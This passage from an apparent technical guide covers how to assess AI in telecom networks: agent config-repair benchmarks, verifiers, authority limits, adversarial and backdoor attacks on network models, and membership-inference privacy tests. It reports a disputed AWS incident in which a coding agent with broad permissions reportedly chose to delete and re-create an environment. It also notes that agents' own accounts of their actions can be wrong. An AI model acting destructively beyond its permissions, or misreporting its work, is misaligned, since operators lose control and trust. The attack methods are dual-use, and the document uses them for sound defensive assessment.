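If 1,500 requirements fail at the start, and a model fixes 900 of them but breaks 150 others, it scores 900/1,650 = 54.5% restored and 150/1,650 = 9.1% broken. The 1,650 excludes requirements that were met both before and after the model's changes, so 9.1% is not the share of all requirements that broke.

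| Model | Restored | Broken | Networks repaired completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

Even the best model failed to fully repair three-quarters of the networks, and it broke more than twice the share of requirements that Claude 4.5 Opus did. Models did worse on larger networks, and when there were several faults, they often fixed only some before stopping. The networks and faults are synthetic because real configurations are confidential, and newer models may do better. The figures are a good reason to use a verifier, but they are not a reliable estimate of a current agent's error rate.

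Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, gave models on the same benchmark the tools of an agent. The models could choose which files to read and make edits over as many as 30 steps. In some runs they could also call the verifier along the way:

| Model | Restored, without and with the verifier | Broken, without and with the verifier |
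|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45.2% → 40.8% | 4.4% → 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.6% → 20.0% | 5.6% → 2.9% |

The verifier's feedback cut the damage by about half or more, though GPT-5 mini also fixed less, apparently because it became more cautious. Some damage remained because the agent could still submit an edit that broke requirements, and if it ran out of steps, the system submitted whatever it had. An operator should therefore also run the verifier after the agent has finished and refuse any change that fails. In this experiment, that rule would have stopped every broken requirement that Batfish can detect, but it would have left more of the original faults in place. Batfish also scored the results, so they would not reveal an error in how it represents a router.

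### What a network verifier misses

The accepted change in the example could still cause an outage. If A sends 6 Gbit/s and the link from E to D can carry only 5, the link will drop a sixth of the traffic. The database remains reachable, though, and the verifier reports no problem. Finding this overload requires a separate calculation that uses link capacities and a traffic forecast.

A verifier that computes only the final routes will also not show problems that occur while routes are changing. Routers learn of a change at slightly different moments, and packets can circle between two of them until the routers agree. Asadli and colleagues therefore suggest also giving agents live routing tables and packet traces, to cover temporary and performance-related faults.

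A requirement may hold only while every link works. If the link between A and F fails, A's traffic takes the direct link and bypasses the firewall. That weakness existed before the agent changed anything, but checking the network with every link working does not reveal it. Cornetto checks each network in one state only. Other verifiers can also examine link failures, and an operator should use one for security requirements.

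Verifiers also don't cover some network functions. *Astragalus* (2026), a repair tool that chooses fixes using preset heuristics instead of a language model, relies on a simulator of routing protocols, so it cannot repair errors in address translation or in rules that forward traffic by something other than its destination. The gap is wider for RAN Guardian, because a routing verifier cannot compute what happens to phones when an agent reallocates radio resources. The operator needs a simulated cell or a digital twin to check those changes, and both have the weaknesses of simulation.

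A misread request is the hardest error to catch. Suppose the engineer wanted A's traffic off the busy link only during the evening peak, and the agent made the change permanent. The change would be wrong even though it met every requirement. *Towards Agentic Test-Driven Quality Assurance for 6G Networks* (Tranoris, Agko and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having an agent restate the request as an explicit specification, including quality targets and cost, which the user must confirm. Other agents then derive both the technical orders and the acceptance tests from the confirmed version before any equipment is changed. The confirmation matters most because any error the user misses will enter both the orders and the tests, and the tests will pass. The prototype has so far covered only the conversation with the user, in which the open-source models varied considerably in how reliably they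 used their tools and in what they made up.

### Looking for 3GPP concepts inside the model

Because a model can pass output tests for the wrong reason, Jiang and colleagues propose mechanistic auditing, which looks for the right rule in the model's internal activations. Each activation mixes many concepts, so the auditor first trains a sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. The audit then has three steps:

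1. **Locate.** The auditor runs the model on many signalling scenarios, using predicates such as the one for event A3 to label each as true or false. Features that are strongly active when a condition holds and weak when it does not are "aligned" with that concept.
2. **Remove.** The auditor suppresses the aligned features and measures the loss of accuracy. Removing the same number of random features gives a baseline, and the loss on unrelated tasks shows whether the effect is specific to the concept.
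3. **Check single decisions.** When a condition holds in live operation, its features should be active and the decision should follow from them. A decision made while they are inactive counts as a shortcut. The operator can log suspect decisions or block them and fall back to rule-based logic.

Jiang and colleagues tried the locating and removing steps on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They built 5,000 questions from recorded 4G signalling and used 500 to adapt the model, 3,500 to train the autoencoder and 1,000 for testing. The adapted model answered 59.2% of the test questions correctly, up from 10.0%.

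| Features removed | Questions | Effect on accuracy | Effect of removing as many random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aligned features in the last layer | All test questions | 59.2% → 4.2% | 59.2% → 46.8% |
| 58 handover features | About handover | 96% → 0% | Under 2 points |
| 58 handover features | Not about handover | Down 8.5 points | Under 2 points |

This is strong evidence that the model depends on those 58 features to answer handover questions, but weaker evidence that it applies the handover rule. Some of the features may only mark the topic, and removing them would ruin the answers just as much. An auditor could test whether the model applies the rule by changing one measurement so that the rule's condition no longer holds, then checking whether the features and the answer both change.

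The share of a model's features that align with 3GPP concepts does not indicate how competent the model is. Across eight models, this share was between 45% and 52%, yet two of them answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. A supplier that advertises a high share has therefore given very little evidence of its model's competence.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The audit covers only decisions governed by the 15 concepts in its library, and three of those had no aligned feature. The questions came from recordings and each answer was judged on its own, whereas a live handover affects later measurements. Nobody has measured how often suspect decisions are wrong, or how much delay blocking would add on a real platform. The autoencoder may misrepresent the model's computation, especially when radio conditions differ from those in its training data. Every model update also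 requires repeating the first two steps. The audit may also raise false alarms, because it expects a handover whenever A3 holds, even if the target cell is full.

Before relying on the audit, an operator can test it on models for which the correct result is already known. Jiang and colleagues suggest using one model trained to exploit a shortcut and another built to follow the rule. The method applies only to language models, so it cannot check the slice allocator. It also needs the model's activations, which operators can seldom get when they rent a model through a cloud service.

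### Limits on authority, and human approval

Because these checks leave gaps, the operator also has to restrict what an agent can do. The software that executes commands should enforce the restriction, since a model may disregard an instruction in its prompt. For an agent like RAN Guardian, that software could accept changes only to listed radio settings, within fixed ranges and in at most ten cells an hour. It could also reject any command to switch off the last working frequency band in an area. In Tranoris and colleagues' prototype, agents interpret requests, but a deterministic program carries out the orders.

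Human approval is the usual safeguard for larger changes. Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, reports that the company is keeping it for critical changes as it moves towards more autonomous networks. Approval works only if reviewers examine the changes carefully. RAN Guardian took a hundred or so actions in its first month, or three to four a day, which is few enough for an engineer to examine each one. An agent that proposed a change every minute would need 120 hours of review a day at five minutes per change. At that rate, the operator has to sort changes by risk, using fixed criteria such as the number of users affected and whether staff can reverse the change quickly. The agent's own estimate of the risk is a poor criterion. Approvers should also see the verifier's results, because an edited line may look harmless even when its effects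 are not.

A disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025 shows why permissions matter, although its cause is disputed. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it decided to "delete and re-create the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which notes that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people because AWS never published its internal report. Employees told the Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that AI tools received the same permissions as the engineer using them and that no second person had to approve the changes. They also described another incident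 involving an AI tool.

Amazon rejects this account. In a statement, it attributed the disruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual action. It said the event briefly interrupted one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and called the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false. Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

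It is unclear from the public evidence whether the agent or the engineer made the decisive mistake. The accounts are much closer on permissions, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Whoever was at fault, a network operator can take the same precaution by giving the agent its own, narrower permissions and requiring a second person to approve any deletion.

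### Proving that an agent stayed within its limits

A published record of the commands and approvals would have answered most of the questions about the AWS disruption. Telecom operators have a similar evidence gap. In a survey by TM Forum, an industry association, and IBM, 72% of communication providers considered their AI capabilities trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it, according to TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*. Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, argues that an operator has to be able to reconstruct which agent acted, on what instructions, what it changed and whether its permissions allowed the change, and that having logs is not enough.

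In October 2026 TM Forum announced a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification with the consultancy Accenture and ten founding operators. It covers policies, people, processes and platform controls, and operators must produce evidence of how well these work. At a TM Forum hackathon the same month, the winning team demonstrated controls for simulated network operations. When an operation exceeded set limits, the controls stopped it and passed the decision to a person. TM Forum has an interest in demand for its certificate. Good governance also does not show that a particular network change was correct.

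An assessor needs a record of each change: the original request, the model version, the exact commands, the verifier's result, the name of any approver and the state of the network afterwards. The software that executes the commands should write this record, because a language model's account of its own actions can be wrong. In RAN Guardian, the agent that makes the changes also documents them, so an assessor should compare its reports with the commands that the network's management system logged.

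## Testing resistance to attack

A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to behaviour under attack, because an attacker can create the failing condition on purpose. An operator might accept an allocator that goes wrong once in 100,000 decisions, but not if somebody can trigger that failure every second. The assessor therefore has to find out what a particular attacker could make the component do, which depends on the attacker's access.

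### The threat model

A threat model is a written description of what an attacker can change, what they can observe, what they know about the component and what they want. The assessor writes it first because each point of access needs a different test.

| Point of access | Who has it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Radio signals | Anyone nearby with a suitable transmitter | Transmit interference in a shielded room, up to a stated power |
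| Measurement reports | Owners of phones | Send false reports from a stated number of phones |
| The controller's shared database | Suppliers of other applications on the controller | Install a test application with normal permissions and alter the entries it can write |
| Training data | Anyone whose records enter the training set | Train a copy on contaminated data and compare it with the original |
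| The model file | Anyone who stores, ships or installs it | Check the file's signature and look for hidden behaviour |

*Rogue Cell* (2025) adds an attacker that a buyer could easily overlook, an untrusted cell that misleads the xApp steering traffic around the network.

Measurement reports are the hardest of these inputs to protect. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, points out that authentication proves which phone sent a report but not that its content is true. An attacker may not even need to falsify the report, because a phone shielded with metal foil will truthfully report a terrible signal and pass every cryptographic check. The slice allocator is exposed to this by design, since one of its properties requires that a poorer signal never lead to fewer blocks. An allocator that satisfies this property can still reward people for worsening their own reception.

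The threat model also has to state what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, while a black-box attacker sees at most its inputs and outputs. An assessor who has the model file can simulate either attacker. An assessor without the file can simulate only the black-box attacker, and may therefore underestimate what an employee of the supplier could do.

### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and extraction

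In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a live input, but not the model itself, so that the model makes a wrong decision. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data so that the model learns something wrong. Some papers on Open RAN also use "poisoning" for false data written into the controller while it runs. A test report should specify which kind of attack was tested, because testing live inputs does not show who could tamper with the training set.

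A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attacker can plant it by altering the training data or the weights. Random testing is very unlikely to find a backdoor, because even a million random tests would almost certainly miss a trigger that requires six inputs to fall within narrow ranges.

Proof works much better here, at least for small models. If a verification engine proves that the allocator never sharply cuts a slice's blocks when the slice's signal worsens slightly, that result covers every trigger in the operating range, however rare. The proof rules out only backdoors that break this property, and it does not cover triggers outside the range, though a few lines of ordinary code can reject out-of-range inputs.

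Testing for poisoning usually needs the supplier's help. The supplier adds a stated share of false records, say 1%, to the training data, trains a copy of the model on it, and lets the assessor compare the two versions. If the supplier refuses, the assessor can still find out whether live measurements are used in later training. If they are, false reports can affect later versions of the model.

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its observed inputs and outputs. The copy may reveal a commercial secret, but the main security concern is that an attacker can try thousands of evasions on it without touching the live network, then use the best one on the real component.

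### Measuring robustness

The usual measure is accuracy at a stated perturbation size, which is the share of decisions that stay correct when an attacker may change each input by up to ε. No single test gives this figure exactly. Suppose a component normally gets 1,000 test cases right. An attack finds a damaging change for 300 of them, and a verification engine proves 500 others safe. The remaining 200 are unresolved, so accuracy under attack lies between 50% and 70%, but a supplier who ran only the attack would report 70%.

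The value of ε should come from the threat model. Suppose the allocator's signal-quality input is the average over 50 phones, each at 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker controls five phones and all five report zero, the average falls by 0.06, to 0.54. Even one phone can lower it by 0.012, so a proof at 0.01, the value in the properties that Zangooei and colleagues checked, would not cover a single dishonest phone reporting zero in this cell.

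There is no list of correct answers for the slice allocator, so the assessor measures damage by counting the extra blocks the five phones can gain for their slice and the additional service-level violations in the other slices. The assessor should run the same attack on the operator's rule-based allocator, where false reports may gain just as many extra blocks.

Physical limits on the attacker matter as much as the numerical size of the change to the input, because a test that ignores them may find attacks that nobody can carry out. For example, a radio attacker has limited power and cannot choose how the signal travels. Someone disguising traffic can enlarge or delay a packet, but usually cannot shrink it or send it earlier.

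### An attack through the controller's database

In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) studied a malicious application on the RIC that could read another application's data and decisions and write altered data into the shared database. The attacker did not know the other application's model.

The first target was an xApp that examines images of the radio spectrum and decides whether a jammer is interfering. Gajjar and colleagues trained copies of the xApp's model on its observed decisions, then used the copies to design changes to its input. The table gives the xApp's accuracy on inputs changed using two of the copies, one with the same layout as the original and one, DenseNet, with a different layout.

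| Limit on the change (ε) | Same layout, change tailored to each input | DenseNet, change tailored to each input | DenseNet, one fixed change for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54.8% | 91.8% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 22.0% | 87.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 5.8% | 66.2% | 89.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.0% | 39.8% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 22.1% | 37.3% |

For small changes, knowing the layout made a very large difference. A tailored change took about four seconds to compute with DenseNet, but an xApp must act within one second, so the attack would have missed 87.5% of the inputs. The fixed change is computed in advance, so the last column is more realistic for an xApp. In that column, the xApp's performance hardly drops until ε reaches 0.2. On inputs scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 allows changes of half the range, which a simple plausibility check might catch. However, when Gajjar and colleagues compared attacks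 with similar average distances from the original data, the fixed change did slightly more damage than tailored ones.

A copy's agreement with the original xApp was a poor predictor of how much damage an attack built from it would do. One copy matched 98.8% of the xApp's decisions, yet its fixed change at ε = 0.5 left the xApp 76.4% accurate. Another copy matched only 82.8%, but its fixed change reduced accuracy to 59.8%. An assessor who tests for extraction should therefore try the resulting attacks on the real component as well as measuring agreement.

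Gajjar and colleagues ran this experiment on a 4G/5G testbed that transmitted over the air, with a real jammer. Under attack, the xApp failed to detect the interference, the network kept a fixed transmission format instead of adapting, and errors rose while throughput fell. The attacker altered the controller's data directly, not through the air, so the experiment is good evidence of what a rogue application could do but doesn't show whether an outsider with only a transmitter could do the same.

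The second target was an rApp that saves power by switching cells off, and the attacker wanted to cause a particular wrong decision. With the most effective copy at ε = 0.5, the attack produced that decision in 68.8% of attempts and a wrong decision of any kind in 90.0%. At ε = 0.05, the figures were 1.2% and 7.5%. In a network emulator, the attack switched off two of six extra-capacity cells at a busy time. Their users moved to a cell that was already serving others, and throughput dropped sharply.

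In the rApp results, with DenseNet as the copy, the targeted attack succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at ε = 0.3 but only 32.4% at ε = 0.5. A larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack must succeed at least as often. When measured success falls as the limit grows, the search has missed better attacks, and the assessor should use the higher figure for the larger limit too.

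### An attack through the radio link

*Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the two-sided model in which a phone compresses its description of the channel and a base station reconstructs it. The attacker transmits while the phone is measuring the base station's reference signals, so the phone compresses a false measurement. Error checks on the feedback link do not detect the attack because the phone's report arrives without bit errors.

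The study is a simulation. The attacker has 32 antennas and 40% of the energy of the legitimate reference signals, and its average path to the phone is as strong as the base station's. It knows both halves of the model but not the current state of any channel. Channel error in the table is the energy of the error as a share of the channel's energy, so a decoder that always returned zero would have an error of 100%.

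| Condition | Channel error | Data rate (bit/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8% | 3.29 |
| Random noise with the same transmit energy | 9% | 3.28 |
| Designed attack, strong direct path to the phone | 121% | 2.43 |
| Designed attack, no direct path | 15% | 3.22 |

The designed signal cut the data rate by about a quarter, while random noise of the same energy barely reduced it. A laboratory that tested this system only with ordinary interference would have passed it. The effect depended heavily on whether the attacker's signal had a direct path to the phone, because without one the attacker could not predict how the signal would arrive. An attacker who somehow knew the exact path could reduce the rate to about 2.3 even without a direct one.

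Zhai and colleagues also tried an attack designed to maximise the error in the phone's own channel estimate. It produced a larger error there than an attack aimed at the final result, but a smaller error at the base station, because compression and reconstruction changed its effect. The assessor should therefore search for the worst case of the whole chain, since adding up the worst cases of its parts can identify the wrong signal as the most damaging.

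### Disguising traffic

A traffic classifier guesses which application produced an encrypted connection, often from its first few packets. In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) tested how easily someone could make one application's traffic pass for another's. They present this as a way to evade a censor, but an operator that gives some applications priority faces the same attack. The attacker controls both ends of a tunnel and can add padding and delay, but does not remove, reorder or shrink packets. Wu and colleagues train the attack on substitute models, so it never queries the deployed classifier.

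The tests used recorded traffic to measure how often the classifier accepted the disguise. When the attack could see all of the first 30 packets before changing any, it succeeded 82.0% of the time on one data set and 81.8% on another. On a live connection, the first packet has to be sent before the later ones exist. With that restriction, success fell to 33.2% and 5.6%, respectively. The classifiers were the same in both tests, so nearly all of their apparent weakness on the second data set came from letting the attack see later packets in advance.

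### A defence has to face an attacker who knows it

Many defences look strong because the evaluator reuses an attack designed for the undefended system. Suppose the operator adds a filter that rejects any fall of more than 0.05 in a slice's average signal quality between two reports. The filter blocks the five dishonest phones when they act together, because they cause a fall of 0.06. But if their owner knows the rule, three phones can lower their reports first and the other two a moment later, causing falls of 0.036 and 0.024, which the filter accepts.

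In adversarial training, the most common defence for the model itself, the supplier generates attacks during training and teaches the model to give the right answer despite them. Zhai and colleagues retrained the phone's encoder and the base station's decoder in this way, while the attack kept adapting to them. This cut the channel error caused by the original attack from 121% to 44%. When they froze the defended model and designed a new attack for it, the error rose to 59%, which is the figure an assessor should use.

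Even the 59% overstates the defence's benefit. The data rate under the new attack was 2.59 with the defence, 2.43 without it, and 3.29 with no attack, so the defence halved the error but recovered less than a fifth of the lost rate. In a separate comparison with equal training time, the defence also raised the error in normal operation from about 6% to 9%. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate defended model for each attack strength and type of path, but a real phone could not determine these in advance.

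Training against one fixed attack was much less effective than training against an adapting one. After the attacker adapted again, the errors were 130% and 60% respectively. This fits the warning in *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) that adversarial training can overfit to known attacks. Gajjar and colleagues' attack also overcame adversarial training, but it needed larger changes to the data. In *NetGuise*, the disguise still worked 43.5% of the time after four rounds in which both classifier and attack retrained, although the attack again had access to all 30 packets. The disguise worked much less often when the classifier watched more packets or relied less on features that the sender can alter.

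An operator can use a supplier's claim that a model is "hardened" only if the supplier states the attack used in training, the new attack used in testing, and the performance lost in normal conditions.

### How much access is realistic

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take these results. Wu and colleagues object that many published attacks assume a complete connection, repeated queries to the classifier, or changes to abstract features that no real sequence of packets could produce. Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and Gajjar and colleagues assume one who can write to the controller's database. An attacker outside the network normally has none of these advantages.

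Open networks give more parties access that an attacker could use. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, note that Open RAN gives independently developed applications access to network observations and control actions. SNS JU's *AI/ML Frameworks for smart networks and services* describes marketplaces in which several parties would share models and data sets. An operator may also let outside companies subscribe to analytics about its radio network, and Gajjar and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a subscriber used the analytics to time a jammer.

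The O-RAN Alliance requires applications to have certificates and signed packages, and requires the controller to limit what each application may read and write. Gajjar and colleagues argue that these safeguards stop impostors better than they stop an approved application containing dormant malicious code, much as harmful apps can pass the checks of phone app stores. They add that most controllers do not monitor how an application behaves after installation.

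Some attacks need very little access. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, tested industrial network intrusion detectors that count packets in fixed time windows. The attacker only shifts the timing of their own packets and never queries the detector. On two data sets, detection worsened for traffic with enough packets to spread across windows and hardly changed for the rest. An attack that could query the detector succeeded more often, but needed many queries for each window.

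The dispute matters less for a particular network than for the literature, because the operator can look up who has access. In Gajjar and colleagues' attack, read access is enough to copy the target's model, but the attacker cannot mislead the target if no other application can write to the entries that the target reads. The operator can check this in an afternoon by listing write permissions, but needs to repeat the check whenever it adds an application. Some rApps must have write access because they process measurements for others, and those deserve the full test. For everything else, it makes sense to report the white-box result as an upper limit on the damage found so far, and to base the decision on an attacker with the access the network grants.

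### What changes in security practice

A weakness in learned behaviour may have no faulty line of code to correct, and later retraining can bring it back after it has been fixed. The operator should therefore keep a record of every successful attack and rerun each one on every new version. The assessor also has to repeat the search for weaknesses, because a new version may have new ones.

Vulnerability notices for learned components need more detail than conventional notices, which list the affected software versions. Two operators may run the same version of an allocator with different weights, because each retrained it on its own traffic, and an attack may work on only one of them. A useful notice identifies the weights, the access the attacker needed, the size of the change the attacker made and the damage it caused.

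Protecting a model is also different from ensuring that it acts correctly. Al-Eryani observes that the O-RAN Alliance's controls for machine learning cover matters such as model integrity, model access and the poisoning of training data. None of these controls checks whether an action suits the current state of the network. An intact model from an approved supplier can pass them all and still take blocks from the wrong slice.

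Ordinary security flaws remain easier to exploit than models. Gajjar and colleagues cite a 2025 speech in which the technical chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre blamed basic flaws such as default passwords for a large share of telecom breaches. They also point to built-in passwords and unchecked inputs in community-developed controller software, and to a published vulnerability in how that software reads messages from base stations. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the controller, without needing to fool a model, to send users' traffic down routes that lead nowhere.

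An assessor with two weeks should use the first days to test passwords, permissions, software updates and the code that reads incoming messages, and only then design inputs to mislead the allocator. If a rogue application can already order the base station to take blocks from a slice, the application's owner has no reason to trick the allocator into doing so.

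## Testing what a model reveals about subscribers

Some attackers want information about a network's users rather than control of the network's decisions. They can extract some of this information from a trained model, even without access to the records it was trained on. An operator that accepts a model therefore needs to know what data the supplier used and how much of that data someone could recover from the model.

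### Why removing names is not enough

Models that predict handovers or plan capacity learn from location records that show which cell a phone used and when. Traffic and signalling records show when a phone connects, how much data it sends and sometimes which applications it runs. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* treats the set of apps a person uses in a month as a fingerprint and finds that it changes only slowly. A model can learn to locate a phone even from radio-channel measurements, because the echoes that reach the phone depend on its position. The operators' alliance NGMN warns in *6G Trustworthiness Considerations* (2023) that a compromised positioning service could let someone track users.

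Suppliers often delete names and phone numbers before training, but the location records that remain can still identify a person. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people that gave positions hourly, to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. An attacker could get such points from geotagged posts or by watching someone make calls.

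Critics objected that such figures reflect small data sets, and one estimated that only 1% of people would be unique among about 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested this with records of a million people. Four points singled out 98% of them, and a statistical model estimated 93% for a population of 60 million. The proven minimum for that larger population is 22% with four points and 87% with five. For two points and a million people, the critic's method predicted 30%, but the measured figure was about 70%.

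To put a name to a unique track, an attacker still needs accurate location points for a person who is in the data. These can be as ordinary as a home and a work address. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a study in which those two addresses were enough to identify up to 35% of users from their two most visited towers.

Making locations coarser gives only limited protection against re-identification, especially when more points are known. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, merging locations at a scale of 2.8 kilometres cut the share of people identifiable from four points from 75% to 40%. With eight points, the share fell only from 80% to 64%.

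Averages and totals, such as the slice allocator's inputs, protect people only while the group is large. At three in the morning a slice may have only one active phone, so the slice's average signal quality is that phone's signal quality. Comparing two totals can also expose someone. If six phones used 55 Mbit/s in total and five of them used 48, the sixth used 7.

### A membership-inference test, step by step

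Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026) warns that attackers may use a model to infer facts about people in its training set, even after the supplier has de-identified the data. The basic test for this is membership inference, which checks whether one person's records were in the training data. How much a positive result matters depends on the data set. Most people would not mind being known to appear in a national operator's logs, but they might mind if the model was trained only on phones seen at an addiction clinic. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) counts smart metering among the fields where confirming that someone took part is itself a breach.

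The test relies on models usually making smaller errors on records they have trained on. Suppose a model predicts which cell a phone will enter next and gives each neighbouring cell a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct cell, so a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of about 0.5, and 0.33 gives about 1.1. The steps below adapt the likelihood-ratio test that Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, designed for single records:

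1. The supplier picks subscribers at random, puts half of them in the training data and keeps the list sealed.
2. For each subscriber, the assessor trains many copies of the model, called shadow models, on similar data. Half of the copies include that subscriber's records.
3. The assessor runs the subscriber's records through every shadow model and fits one bell curve to the losses of the copies that included the records and another to the rest.
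4. The assessor runs the same records through the supplier's model and divides the height of the first curve at the resulting loss by the height of the second.
5. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, the assessor guesses "member". Other people known to be outside the training data serve to set the threshold, so that only 1% of them exceed it.
6. The supplier opens the list, and the assessor counts the correct and false guesses.

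Suppose models trained on one subscriber's records have an average loss of 0.5 on those records, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and models trained without them have an average loss of 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the supplier's model has a loss of 0.5 on the same records, the normal densities at that loss are 1.99 and 0.18. Their ratio is about 11, which is strong evidence that the records were in the training data.

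Each person needs separate curves because some people are easy to predict. A commuter who takes the same train every day will have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on their records. Carlini and colleagues found that a simple test that ignored this difference, guessing "member" whenever the loss was low, was right 60% of the time on an image classifier. Yet it was right only 48% of the time among the 1% of cases with the lowest losses, where its guesses should have been most reliable. The assessor should therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of members identified) at a low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. By that measure, the likelihood-ratio test was ten times as powerful as earlier ones.

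The sealed list is the hardest part for an outsider to obtain. Without it, an assessor might use subscribers who joined after training ended as the non-members, but their records also come from a later state of the network. The test could then succeed by recognising new cells or traffic patterns, which would not be evidence of a privacy leak.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle for small models. Leading tests need hundreds of shadow models, according to *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reports better results with a method that takes less than 5% of the computation. Training hundreds of copies of a model the size of the slice allocator is feasible anyway, but *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) finds that the full procedure is often impractical for models of text and other sequences.

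### Differential privacy and what a test can say about it

Differential privacy puts a limit on how well any such test can do. Let M be a training algorithm that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two data sets that are identical except that D′ lacks one person's records. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

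and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. When ε is small, one person's records hardly affect which model comes out. The term δ allows for rare exceptions and should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

Now let S contain every model for which the membership test answers "yes" about this person. The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

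true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If a test identifies 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and δ is close to zero, then e^ε must be at least 0.10/0.01 = 10. So ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3, and a supplier's claim that ε is 1 would be wrong.

| Claimed ε | Highest true-positive rate it permits at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55% |
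| 8 | 99.97% |

The last row comes from applying the exchanged version of the inequality to the answer "no". A supplier can truthfully advertise differential privacy with an ε of 8, but that guarantee alone rules out almost nothing.

The unit of protection matters as much as ε. Some suppliers protect single records rather than subscribers. If a subscriber contributes 1,000 records and each is protected at ε = 0.01, the guarantee for that subscriber can be as weak as ε = 10.

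Sampling error weakens the conclusion from a test. Suppose the 10% and 1% came from 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so the test correctly identified 100 members and wrongly flagged 10 non-members. With 95% confidence overall, the true-positive rate is at least 8.2% and the false-positive rate at most 1.8%, which shows only that ε is at least about 1.5. Testing ten times as many people would raise this bound to about 2.0. Even with no mistakes, a test on the original 2,000 people could not show an ε above about 5.6. These figures are also valid only if the results are independent, but all the guesses concern a single trained model. Repeating the test on several retrained models gives better evidence.

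All these calculations give a minimum for ε, never a maximum. A failed attack, like a search that finds no bad cases, may simply have been a poor one. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simple loss test identified no members on a model that the likelihood-ratio test could attack. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) traces the progress from attacks that need the model's full list of probabilities to ones that need only its final answer, so hiding the probabilities is not a dependable defence. A maximum for ε has to come from a proof about the training algorithm, so an assessor needs process evidence for this claim.

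### Federated learning

In federated learning, each phone or base station trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a server, which combines them. This removes the central store of subscriber records, so an intruder has no single database to steal. SNS JU lists the method among the privacy measures proposed for 6G.

The changes can still reveal the data that produced them. Suppose a phone trains on one record whose inputs include its position, scaled to 0.30 east and 0.70 north. In the first layer, one training step changes each of a neuron's weights by the corresponding input times some factor, and changes the neuron's constant by the factor alone. If the factor is 0.02, the two position weights change by 0.006 and 0.014, and the constant changes by 0.02. Dividing the first two changes by the third gives 0.30 and 0.70, the phone's exact position.

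When a phone trains on several records at once, the same division gives a weighted average of them. Bakopoulou, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Location Leakage in Federated Signal Maps*, where phones jointly train a model to predict mobile signal strength. In simulations with real mobile data, a server could use one phone's updates to recover the average location of each batch of measurements, then combine these averages into a rough track of the user's movements. Larger and more varied batches made the track less precise.

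Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of many phones' updates, not any single phone's update. It does not change what the finished model has learned, so the assessor should run the same membership test as for a centrally trained model.

### When a model counts as anonymous

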